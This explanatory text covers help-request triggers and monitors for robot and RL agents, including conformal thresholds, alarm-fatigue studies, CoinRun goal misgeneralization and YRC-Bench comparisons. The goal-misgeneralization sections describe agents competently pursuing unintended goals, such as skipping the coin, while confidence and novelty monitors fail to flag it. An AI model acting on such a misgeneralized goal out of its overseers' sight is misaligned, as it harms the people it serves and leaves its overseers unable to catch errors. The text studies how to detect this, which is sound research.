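How much harm a miss does depends mostly on whether the robot can ask again. If it is stuck in front of a closed door, it can ask half a second later with almost no harm done. At the top of a staircase, it may fall before it can ask. Even when the robot has more chances, misses tend to come together, because neighboring states look alike and get similar scores. If misses were independent, a detector with a 10% chance of missing at each step would miss three in a row only once in 1,000 times.

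Many cases lie between the door and the staircase. Römer and colleagues note that recent robot policies often cope with a brief unfamiliar moment, but that several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to cause errors that compound until the policy can't recover. By the time a late call reaches the operator, q may therefore have risen as well as p.

A false alarm takes up the teacher's time, including the switching and working time that Hoque and colleagues measured, and interrupts other work. This burden can be large in intensive care. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of research on hospital alarms, reports that as many as 85% to 99% of alarms there are false or clinically insignificant, and that reacting to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time.

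### How people respond to frequent false alarms

People who hear many false alarms respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% matched their response rate to the share of true alarms they expected. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

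This habit would make the detector in the example much less useful. An operator who answered 27% of its 67 requests, without knowing which were correct, would answer about 5 of the 18 correct ones. Including the 2 steps the detector missed, about 15 of the 20 troubled steps would get no help. A stricter threshold might catch only 14 of the 20 but raise just 5 false alarms. About 74% of its requests would then be correct, and an operator who answered 74% of them would help on about 10 troubled steps, twice as many as with the looser threshold.

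Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that caught 80% of faulty products and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. By the second round, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and almost all of them when 70% or more were true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of them.

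Ignoring the alarms was partly rational. Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the best policy was to ignore every alarm if fewer than half were true. A robot's operator has a reason to answer that these students lacked, because a miss might be 100 times as bad as a needless look. Still, another 16 of the 35 students answered some alarms and ignored others. When alarms are indistinguishable, that is no better than treating them all the same way under any fixed set of payoffs.

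In the second experiment, the students could check an alarm against other data before responding, which sharply reduced the cry-wolf effect. Making the check more laborious didn't remove this benefit, but the workload from an additional task affected it. So operators might tolerate more false alarms from a robot that sends a camera image with its request, at least until they have too many robots to look at.

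False alarms may also do more harm than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centered while watching a gauge for failures. One group's alarm caught all 40 failures but went off on 32 of 40 normal trials. Another group's alarm never went off wrongly but missed 32 failures. Both alarms were right 60% of the time, but students with the first were worse at telling failures from normal readings. Even when their alarm was silent, they also followed the target worse than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they no longer trusted the silence and were checking the gauge themselves. Each group had only about eight students.

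A driving study had a similar result. In Song and Wolfe (2026), *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watched dashcam videos and reported hazards. Beeps helped them respond faster even though the beeps were missing for 20% of hazards and sometimes came late. In a second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard, and beeps sounded in some of these too. The beeps then gave no benefit, whether they were right 80% or 50% of the time. False alarms may not explain the whole difference, because the second experiment also made hazards rarer. The participants were also already so accurate (93%) that warnings could help little.

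The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from professionals at work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 real-world alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Although 47% were false, controllers at centers with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. The controllers often acted before the alert, so they were evidently following the traffic themselves. An operator who looks at a robot only when alerted is in a position closer to that of the students.

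### Percentiles and request budgets

An engineer who knew p and q in every state could set the threshold directly from the cost rule. Most engineers have only the detector's scores on past states, and the simplest method is to set the threshold at a percentile of those scores. With 10,000 familiar steps, a threshold at the 99th percentile leaves 100 steps above it. These steps should be kept out of the detector's training data, because the detector usually gives lower scores to steps it was trained on than to equally ordinary new ones.

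A 1% chance of an alarm at each step can also add up to a large chance over a whole delivery. If the alarms were independent, a 200-step delivery would have a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87% chance of at least one. Alarms tend to cluster, so the real figure is lower, but the engineer can't work out how much lower from the percentile alone.

With a request budget, the same calculation starts from the teacher's availability. In ThriftyDAgger, the user chooses the share of steps α on which the robot may ask for help, and the system sets each threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of states the robot has visited. At two steps per second, a budget of 1% allows about 72 request steps an hour. The robot gets control back only once its estimated risk is below the median for those past states.

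The budget doesn't depend on how much help the robot needs. If 2% of steps need help, a 1% budget leaves half of them without it, even with a perfect detector. If no steps need help, the robot still asks on about 1% of them. Because the threshold comes from past scores, the robot will exceed the budget in a new building where everything scores high, which is when the operator is likely to be busiest.

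A budget also implies how much worse a failure is than a request, even if no one has thought about it. Suppose that at the threshold the student is 5 percentage points more likely to fail than the teacher. By the cost rule, the engineer is treating a failure as 20 times as bad as a request.

### Conformal calibration on successful runs

Conformal prediction chooses the threshold so as to limit false alarms over a whole run. In its simplest form it works like this:

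1. The robot completes n successful runs in familiar conditions, separate from the runs that trained the detector.
2. The engineer computes the score at every step and keeps only the highest score from each run.
3. The engineer picks α, the largest acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm.
4. After sorting the n highest scores from low to high, the engineer takes number k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
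5. In use, the robot calls the teacher as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

With 39 successful deliveries and an α of 5%, k = 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 39 values, say 0.031. If the next successful delivery is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 40th when added to those 39 values. It causes an alarm only if it ranks in the top two, which has a 2/40, or 5%, chance of happening.

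The argument requires only that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The scores can have any distribution, and the steps within a run can depend on each other. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set of 39 runs can give a higher rate. A strict limit isn't possible with few runs. Römer and colleagues had ten for each of their physical tasks, so even if the threshold is set at the highest calibration score, the chance that a single new score exceeds it can be as high as 1 in 11, or 9%.

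A constant threshold suits a score that stays level, but many scores rise and fall during a task. Xu and colleagues therefore use a band that changes over time. They split the successful runs into two groups. The first gives the average score μ_t at each step and a typical spread s_t. For each run in the second group, they find the largest amount by which its score rises above the average, measured in spreads. The (1 − α) quantile of those amounts is h, and the threshold is

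τ_t = μ_t + h · s_t

If h is 2.5, a step with an average of 0.010 and a spread of 0.004 has a threshold of 0.020. A later step, near the elevator, might have an average of 0.020 and a spread of 0.006, which gives a threshold of 0.035. A score of 0.025 would trigger a call to the operator at the first step but not at the second.

Not every threshold that varies over time has this protection. Römer and colleagues also tried taking a separate quantile at each step, but their proof doesn't cover that version because a run gets a new chance to cross the threshold at every step.

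None of this limits misses, because the calculation includes no failed runs. Suppose an engineer replaces the novelty score with a random number drawn once per delivery. After the same calibration, it still raises false alarms on only 5% of successful deliveries, but it also catches only 5% of the failures. As *SAFECAST* (2026) explains, lowering α raises the threshold, which reduces false positives but can only catch the same failures or fewer. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about failures would require examples of failure, which they chose not to use. Even with such examples, the guarantee would cover only new failures that resemble the recorded ones.

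### Why the engineer can't tune the threshold on the unfamiliar

The limit on false alarms holds for successful runs on familiar tasks, but the detector is meant to handle unfamiliar states. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states this explicitly. It sets its threshold on familiar robot tasks and keeps it unchanged on altered ones, where the guarantee no longer applies and only tests can show how well the threshold works. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) treats exchangeability as approximately true for new tasks, and supports this by showing that scores on successful runs looked similar in old and new tasks. The similarity is reassuring for those tasks, but it can't be checked in advance for the next new task.

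The approximation can fail. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%. The two conformal thresholds still led to false alarms on more than 10% of successful runs, even when an alarm required both signals. Their tests included altered setups, which the limit doesn't cover. They also reused the detector's training runs for calibration, which strictly speaking invalidates the proof, though they report that it worked well.

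Tuning the threshold for unfamiliar situations is difficult because the cost rule requires knowing how often the student fails at each novelty score. For familiar states, the engineer can estimate this by counting. If the robot failed after 10 of 200 past steps with scores near 0.03, p is about 5%. For a new type of glass door, there are no past steps to count. The engineer can tune on stand-ins, such as posters, moved furniture or simulated test conditions, but a threshold that separates harmless posters from blocked corridors may be wrong for glass, because a more dangerous object doesn't necessarily get a higher score.

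Calibrating in the new setting helped Xu and colleagues' physical robot, but it took extra work. The crumpled towel required 17 successful runs, which means nearly 30 attempts at the robot's success rate of about 60%. Someone had to watch those attempts and deal with the failures before the threshold could be set. In simulation, thresholds from familiar runs still worked well after the researchers moved the camera by 10 centimeters, so recalibration isn't always necessary. But an engineer has to run the robot in the new setting to find out whether it is.

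Until then, the engineer can still reduce the time each request takes the operator. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared two groups of 15 care providers and found that they answered a larger share of alarms when the settings fitted the patient, because there were fewer alarms. A new building has no such history to fit the settings to, but the robot can stop and send a picture so the operator can see whether the alarm is true and, if not, dismiss it in two seconds. Under the cost rule, cutting c from a minute to two seconds makes it worth asking at a much lower chance of failure.

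## Why do detectors miss a goal that has changed?

Most of the delivery robot's failures so far have come from something it does badly, such as lining up with the elevator gap. It can also drive well but go to the wrong place. Suppose every parcel in training went to the last door in its corridor. Driving to the end would earn the same reward as reading the room number, and is probably easier to learn. After deployment, someone sends a parcel to a room halfway along. The robot steers neatly around people and mail carts, passes the right door and stops at the last one.

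Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) formally defined this kind of failure and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it pursues a reward R′ that differs from the training reward R. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent stops doing anything sensible. Their conference slides illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's images. This change is relatively easy to detect because it affects the whole image and may also make the agent's actions erratic.

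The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, which gives the path a probability p_agt(τ). The other is that it is following a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal behind it, which gives the probability p_dev(τ). The agent misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Langosco and colleagues checked this on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a path to the real goal. A mostly random path had a probability of 0.07. By this measure, an agent with the wrong goal looks just as competent as one with the right goal, which is a problem for any trigger that relies on signs of incompetence.

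### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids monsters and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain how an AI model can acquire goals its developers never intended.

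The reward was correct, but the training levels never separated "reach the coin" from "go right". Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. But an engineer can only make this kind of change after noticing that the coin and the wall always appear together, and the hope is that a detector will catch the cases nobody noticed.

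An agent that ignores the coin still often gets it, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a trigger could help such an agent. They trained the student with the coin at the wall and the teacher with the coin in random places, both using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The student then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. Whenever the trigger fired, the teacher's action replaced the student's for a single step,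 and the student did not learn from it. Requests for help did not reduce the reward, so the researchers varied each trigger's threshold and compared the triggers at equal request rates.

Five of the triggers used the student's confidence:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the logit of its most likely action
- the probability of the action it actually chose, which can be a less likely one because the student picks at random according to its probabilities
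- the logit of the action it actually chose
- the entropy of all its action probabilities

Two more detectors used Deep SVDD, which scores a state by its distance from the center of the training data. One took the raw image as input, and the other took the hidden features from the next-to-last layer of the student's network.

All seven triggers beat the student playing without help, even at low request rates. Trinh and colleagues also tried asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking clearly beat all five confidence scores, which performed about equally well, and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Most of the triggers' benefit therefore came from having a better player choose some of the actions, not from asking at the right moments.

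The confidence scores mostly triggered requests for the teacher's help at the far right wall, after the student had already passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this may be because the student realizes at the wall that there is no coin to be found. A simpler explanation is that the student was unsure at the wall because it had almost no practice choosing actions there, since training levels ended as soon as it touched the coin. It had plenty of practice moving right in the middle of a level, and a coin on a platform doesn't make moving right any harder, so its confidence would stay high there even when moving right meant missing the coin.

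A single action from the teacher also helps little at the wall. If the teacher moves one step left, the student probably moves right again on the next step. Near the coin, one action can decide whether the student lands on it or jumps over it. If the student is near the coin for ten steps, random asking at a request rate of 20% has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of bringing in the teacher at least once during those steps. At a rate of 5%, the chance is still 40%. A trigger that uses up its requests at the wall has almost no chance of bringing in the teacher near the coin. Trinh and colleagues likewise suspect that random asking did well because it brought in the teacher early.

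Deep SVDD on hidden features also spread its requests for help through the whole level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between those requests and the appearance of the coin. This may be why it matched the performance of asking at random.

A risk estimate learned in training would probably have failed as well. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent's critic predicted much higher returns at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. A trigger based on those predictions would count reaching an empty wall as a success.

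### What the request rate gives away

Trinh and colleagues set their confidence thresholds at percentiles of the scores from the training levels. The detector requests help when confidence falls below the threshold, so a threshold at the p-th percentile flags p% of training steps. On the test levels, the request rate was also very close to p%.

Let F(τ) be the share of training steps with a confidence score below τ, and G(τ) the same share for test steps. The engineer chooses τ so that F(τ) = p, and in the experiment, G(τ) was also approximately p. Since this held across the range of percentiles, the two distributions of scores must have been nearly the same. Using the scores to tell test steps from training steps would therefore have given an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

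A score that responded to the moved coin would have raised the request rate. Suppose the coin was visibly out of place on 20% of test steps, the trigger fired on half of those, and the other steps scored as they had in training. With a threshold at the 5th percentile, the request rate would have been 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14%. If the rate was near 5%, the coin can have caused very few extra requests.

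Still, some kinds of state may have scored differently than usual even though the totals were similar. If requests were concentrated at the wall, there must have been fewer elsewhere. The teacher's help also changed the test distribution, because each of the teacher's actions affected which states came next and may have kept the student away from the wall. So the scores overall barely showed the shift, though individual scores may have contained some information about it.

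An engineer who monitored only the request rate would have seen the planned 5% and missed that the student kept running past coins.

### Switching policies that trained on the test levels

To find out how much better a trigger could do, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two switching policies directly on levels with moved coins. The policies learned to choose between the student's action and the teacher's at each step to earn more reward. Both far outperformed every other trigger. They serve as an upper benchmark rather than a usable method, because an engineer with access to the test environment could train the student there instead.

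They even outperformed the teacher playing alone, so the student's actions must have been better than the teacher's in some states. The student had become good at getting through levels, and only its goal was wrong. In the notation of the cost rule, q was higher than p in those states, so asking for help there would have lowered the reward even without counting the teacher's time.

The two policies differed in what they received as input:

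| Input to the switching policy | Requests with coin present | Requests with coin absent | Where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps | when the coin appeared in mid-level |
| Student's hidden features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps | near ledges |

The policy that received images called the teacher when the coin appeared and otherwise let the student act, as a good detector should. Even with the coin present, it used the student's action on almost nine steps in ten, so a few well-timed actions from the teacher were enough.

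The switching policy that received hidden features called the teacher near ledges, where the next action determines whether the student jumps and how far. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so the teacher's help there often led to a coin without the policy having to detect one.

### Did the student ever represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues infer that the student's hidden features don't capture the coin at all. If they are right, no formula could fix the triggers that use those features, for the same reason that the coffee robot's features might not capture a vase.

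This is plausible because the coin never appeared away from the wall during the student's training, so recognizing the coin too would not have helped a network that already recognized the wall. The critic's behavior also fits this explanation. Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no significant difference.

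But both findings concern what the networks do with the coin, and a network can carry information that it doesn't use. The clearest example is a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner, and when it is placed elsewhere, the mouse often heads for that corner anyway. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) nevertheless identified several channels in the network that track the cheese's location. Someone who only saw the mouse run past the cheese could easily have concluded that the network had no representation of it.

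The comparison with CoinRun isn't exact, because the cheese moved around within its corner during training, so tracking it helped the agent, whereas the coin always sat beside the wall. The maze result shows that the inference from behavior is unreliable, but not that it is wrong for CoinRun.

There are also some hints that the coin affects the agent. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible. Maps of which pixels affected the critic's output gave the end wall more weight than the coin, but did not rule out some influence from the coin. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of a model trained on CoinRun, found internal features that detect various objects in the game. However, Armstrong and colleagues think their agent's small advantage of 3.63 percentage points over the rightward-moving program could come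 entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

Trinh and colleagues say that the switching policy's requests don't depend on the coin's location, yet the policy asked less than half as often with the coin present as without it. If it asked near ledges and coins were often on ledges, it should have asked more often with the coin present. Perhaps scenes without a coin contain more ledges, or perhaps the features hold some information about the coin.

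A more direct test, which Trinh and colleagues didn't run, would be to train a simple classifier to predict from the hidden features whether the coin is on the screen. If the classifier succeeded, the inference would be wrong. Failure would support the inference much better than the ledge strategy does, because the switching policy may not have used a faint signal from the coin when asking for help near ledges already worked so well.

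A faint signal might not help Deep SVDD detect a misplaced coin. Suppose 256 hidden features vary independently around the center, each with a variance of 1. An ordinary state then has an average squared distance of 256 from the center, with a standard deviation of about 23. If one feature tracks the coin and a misplaced coin shifts that feature by 3, the squared distance rises by only about 9 on average. That is well within the normal variation between levels, so the detector would miss the coin even though the network represents it.

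Trinh and colleagues conclude that any trigger added to a trained agent without further supervision will be fundamentally limited unless the agent represents its environment comprehensively. They also conclude that the trigger has to suit the agent's training algorithm. Both conclusions go beyond the evidence, which comes from one algorithm and one game. An engineer can also build a detector that doesn't use the agent's features, and the success of the image-based switching policy shows that the images contain enough information.

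But Deep SVDD had access to the same kind of images and did no better than asking for help at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels to stand out among changing backgrounds, ground colors and monsters. The switching policy overcame this because it received rewards on the test levels, which taught it that the coin mattered. Training only on ordinary levels doesn't teach a detector that the coin's position matters more than the color of the ground.

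So a better representation of the coin would help only if something also made the coin's position affect the detector's output. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about supervised models, such as image classifiers, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that the features and uncertainty a model learns from familiar data alone are fundamentally the wrong basis for detecting unfamiliar data, and that there is no simple fix.

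### What changes when the teacher keeps control

In a follow-up study, Czempin and colleagues (2026) let the teacher keep control until the end of the level. Plaut, a co-author of both studies, presents the results in a chart and short summary, and lists the paper as under submission.

The two best triggers were simple. With one, the student asked for help when its maximum probability fell below a threshold. With the other, it asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did not beat this kind of random asking, which differs from the kind described earlier.

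| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of help | one step | rest of the level |
| "Random" baseline | a chance of asking at every step | one chance of asking, at the start of the level |
| Maximum probability | worse than the baseline | better than the baseline |
| A chance of asking at every step | served as the baseline | better than the baseline |
| Deep SVDD | about equal to the baseline | no better than the baseline |

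Asking at random at every step therefore did well in both studies. The main reversal is that maximum probability went from losing to winning, probably because the takeovers were longer. Low confidence at the wall is a late warning, but a teacher who keeps control has time to walk back and fetch the coin. When the teacher had only one step, the student could undo the help at once. If this explanation is right, the new rules made a late request useful, but the score didn't get better at detecting the coin.

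The chart's scale also runs only from an average return of 8.2 to 9.6, where a coin is worth 10. If those returns are undiscounted, the agents collected the coin in roughly 82% to 96% of levels, so the best and worst results differ by at most about 14 percentage points. Plaut calls the success of all the methods moderate at best.

### Why random requests worked, and when they wouldn't

It may seem odd that asking at random at every step beats asking at random at the start. The difference is that the first method acts as a timer. With a probability q of asking at each step, the chance that the teacher has taken over by step t is

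1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

Suppose q is 0.5%. If the coin lies in the student's path and the level ends after 60 steps, the chance of a takeover is 26%. If the student misses the coin and spends 600 steps jumping against the wall, the chance is 95%. The teacher's time therefore goes mostly to the levels where the student is stuck, even though the trigger takes no input from the screen. A single random draw at the start of the level would be equally likely to call the teacher in either case.

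Plaut's rule of thumb follows the same logic, that an agent that has worked on a task for a while without finishing it should probably ask for help. He adds that the rule works only because the wrong goal is neutral in CoinRun. The student does no damage at the wall, so the teacher can arrive hundreds of steps late and still collect the full reward.

Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. Suppose touching the wall were fatal and the student reached it at step 60. The chance of a takeover before then would be 26%, no higher than in a level of the same length where the student was about to succeed. Raising that chance to 95% would require a q of about 4.9%. The teacher would then take over after about 20 steps on average and play most of every level, including the ones the student could have finished alone. Maximum probability would have a similar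 problem if it still fell mainly at the wall.

If the delivery robot goes to the wrong door and waits for someone to collect the parcel, a timer can call the operator after five minutes and nothing is lost. But if the robot unlocks its lid on arrival, a stranger can take the parcel before the five minutes are up. To prevent that, the robot needs to call the operator as it passes the right door, while it is on a familiar floor and confidently doing what it learned to do.

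Another possibility is to ask the teacher about the goal itself. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It works as follows:

1. The agent trains with the coin at the wall, and the system records which situations earned a reward.
2. The agent explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and receives no reward. The system saves the images from the first 50 steps of each level.
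3. ACE compares the old and new images and produces two possible reward functions that both fit the training data. One rewards reaching the right-hand end and the other rewards reaching the coin.
4. A person looks at one typical image for each and picks the intended one.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

The resulting agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%, after a single choice between two pictures. An agent that received no answer and pursued the average of both goals collected it in 65.42%. One answer about the goal applies to every later level, whereas an action from the teacher in Trinh and colleagues' experiment applied to one step. However, ACE needs images from the changed environment before it can form its question, and the agent collects them while still moving toward the wrong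 goal. This is safe when the worst outcome is ending up at a wall. If reaching the wrong goal were fatal, someone would have to make sure that the exploration stopped in time.

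## How do the triggers compare across many tasks?

CoinRun is only one game, so we can't tell from it which results would hold elsewhere. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) introduced YRC-Bench and used it to compare 23 ways of sharing control between a student and a teacher in 19 environments. YRC stands for "yield and request control", because the student has to decide both when to hand over control and when to take it back. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random often did as well as more sophisticated triggers.

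### Choosing a trigger before meeting the teacher

The student has mastered a set of training tasks. It then faces different tasks alongside a teacher who is good at them. At each step, a switching policy decides which of the two acts. The policy can use the current state and the student's internal computations, but receives nothing from the teacher.

The engineer has to choose this policy using only the student and the training tasks. For the delivery robot, the engineer would set up the trigger in the old building, before anyone has seen the new building or hired the operator. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, calls this problem YRC-0.

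| Suite | Environments | Training tasks | Test tasks | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid (grid puzzles) | 3 | small grids | larger grids | program trained on the test tasks |
| Procgen (video games) | 11 | easy levels | hard levels | program trained on the test tasks |
| CLIPort (simulated robot arm) | 5 | known shapes and colors | new shapes and colors | hand-written rules |

CoinRun is one of the 11 video games, but here the test levels are harder versions of the training levels, and the student's goal is still correct.

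### The price of a request

The switching policy earns the task's reward minus a charge for each step on which the teacher acts:

r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α · R̄ if the teacher acts; otherwise r_t = R(s_t, a_t)

R̄ is the teacher's average reward per step when it does the test tasks alone, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much reward is deducted for the teacher's help. When α is 1, a student that always leaves the work to the teacher ends up with a net reward of about zero.

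Suppose the teacher earns 10 in an episode of 100 steps, so the average reward per step, R̄, is 0.1. With a cautious trigger, the agent asks for help on 60 steps and earns 9 before penalties for asking. With a sparing trigger, it asks on 10 steps and earns 7. The area under the curve summarizes each trigger's reward across penalty levels. For the cautious trigger, it is 0.5 × (9 + 6)/2 + 0.5 × (6 + 3)/2 = 6.0.

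| Rule | Requests | Return at α = 0 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Sparing trigger | 10 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Cautious trigger | 60 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Teacher alone | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |

The benchmark uses six penalties for asking for help, from 1/6 to 1, with 1,600 episodes at each. The error bars come from drawing 256 of those episodes at random for each penalty, computing the area, and repeating this 1,000 times. They reflect chance variation in the episodes but not in the student's training.

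Ranking triggers by area is the same as ranking them at the middle price if each trigger behaves the same way at every price, because its return then falls in a straight line as the price rises. The middle of these six prices is 7/12, or about 0.58. At that price, losing all the reward the teacher would have earned in an episode is as bad as 1.7 episodes of constant help. A fall down the stairs could cost a delivery company far more than that, in which case the best trigger on the benchmark might ask for help much too rarely.

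### Rehearsing with a weaker student

Without the teacher or the test tasks, the engineer can't simply try several thresholds and keep the best. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test conditions:

1. They train a weakened student. For the grids and video games they halved the training, and for the robot arm they used 10 demonstrations instead of 100.
2. On the training tasks, the weakened student plays the student and the real student plays the teacher.
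3. They try each candidate setting of a trigger with this pair and compute the area. For a confidence score, the candidates are every tenth percentile of the scores from 64 practice episodes. For random asking, they are different probabilities of asking.
4. They keep the best setting and use it with the real student and the real teacher on the test tasks.

In the old building, this would mean training a second delivery robot for half as long and letting the fully trained robot act as its operator.

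The engineer needs to know in advance how well the real student does on the test tasks, because that determines how weak the weakened student should be. If the real student averages 9 on the training tasks and 2 on the test tasks, the weakened student would ideally average 2 on the training tasks. Danesh and colleagues accepted a looser match, in which the weakened student earned at most half the real student's training return and at most five times the real student's test return. In this example, an average of 4.5 would have been acceptable.

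They excluded the environments where they couldn't build a weakened student that met these limits. The final 19 include 11 of Procgen's 16 games. They also found that choosing by simulation worked badly in many of the excluded environments, so the remaining ones favor it.

The rehearsal may also be unfair to OOD detectors. The weakened student fails because it has practiced too little, but the rehearsal uses the training tasks, which also supply the detector's reference set. Almost all the states are therefore familiar, so the rehearsal helps little in choosing a novelty threshold for unfamiliar ones. Confidence scores are less affected, because an undertrained network can be unsure even in a familiar state.

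### What the 19 environments showed

Of the 23 methods, 16 did without the test tasks:

- three fixed rules, which were always asking, never asking and tossing a fair coin at every step
- random asking with a tuned probability
- five confidence scores, which were the maximum probability, the maximum logit, the margin, entropy and energy
- Deep SVDD with seven different inputs, made up of the raw observation, the student's hidden features, its action probabilities and every combination of them

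The other seven were switching policies trained on the test tasks, again with one for each input.

Because the wins are spread across methods, Danesh and colleagues conclude that engineers should test several methods on their own problem. That is sensible advice, but the count of wins doesn't show that different tasks suit different triggers. If all 16 methods were equally good and each winner were random, at least one method would win three or more environments about 94% of the time.

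The same problem affects one of the arguments for the simulated rehearsal. Methods tuned with it came first in 14 of the 19 environments, but they made up 13 of the 16 methods, so chance would have given them about 15 wins. Better evidence comes from a test where the researchers instead tuned the best method for each environment on the real test conditions. This barely improved most results, with Bossfight and CoinRun as the main exceptions. The test covered only those methods, however, so the rehearsal may still have produced poor thresholds for Deep SVDD.

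Random asking may have done well because the test tasks are harder throughout. If the student struggles at most steps, the teacher's help is useful at most steps, so its timing matters less. Random asking can also become constant asking or never asking if either does better during tuning.

Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, most clearly in the video games and robot-arm tasks. This compares the averages of the two groups, so a poor choice of input for Deep SVDD lowers that group's average.

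Simple triggers came close to the switching policies trained on the test tasks in three environments: DoorKey, where the student has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal; the video game Climber; and LavaGap, where stepping into lava ends the episode. Confidence scores did well in DoorKey and Climber. In LavaGap, the margin between the two most likely actions came close, as did Deep SVDD when it used hidden features and action probabilities together. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the lava cleanly separates confident moves from uncertain ones at the edge. A trained student also avoids lava, so states at its edge may be both rare in training and dangerous, which is when a novelty score should work best.

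### Switching policies trained on the test tasks

As in the CoinRun study, the researchers set an upper benchmark for the other triggers by using PPO to train switching policies on the test tasks with the real teacher. They used these policies instead of human judges because people often can't tell when an AI agent needs help.

Replacing the simple triggers with these trained policies substantially improved results in 10 of the 19 environments. In all five robot-arm tasks, even the worst trained policy beat every simple trigger. The gap was smallest in a packing task, where the scores were 0.83 and 0.73. In the other four, the worst trained policy beat the best simple trigger by 21% to 40%.

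Danesh and colleagues conclude that the simple triggers' main weakness is that comparing one score with a threshold can't express a complicated strategy. The evidence partly supports this, because choosing the threshold on the real test conditions helped little, while training a network there helped a lot. But the trained networks had far more experience of the test tasks, and the comparison doesn't show that a network could learn an equally good strategy without that experience. A network trained only in the rehearsal might learn the weakened student's particular mistakes, which may differ from those the real student makes later.

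Adding the raw observation to the inputs improved the trained policies in 15 of the 19 environments. The benefit was smaller in the grid puzzles, where the student's features already contained most of the relevant information. The researchers infer that a student trained to work alone doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is both helpful and easy to extract. As in CoinRun, though, these policies learned from rewards on the test tasks which details mattered, so an OOD detector may benefit much less from the same observations.

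### How far the results apply to other detectors

Deep SVDD was the only OOD detector in the comparison, and the researchers ran it with the default settings of the PyOD software library. Bodziony's implementation for PyOD defaults to a small network with layers of 64 and 32 units and no convolutional layers, which networks usually use for images. The benchmark didn't include random network distillation, ensembles or any detector that checks transitions, so its results don't rule them out.

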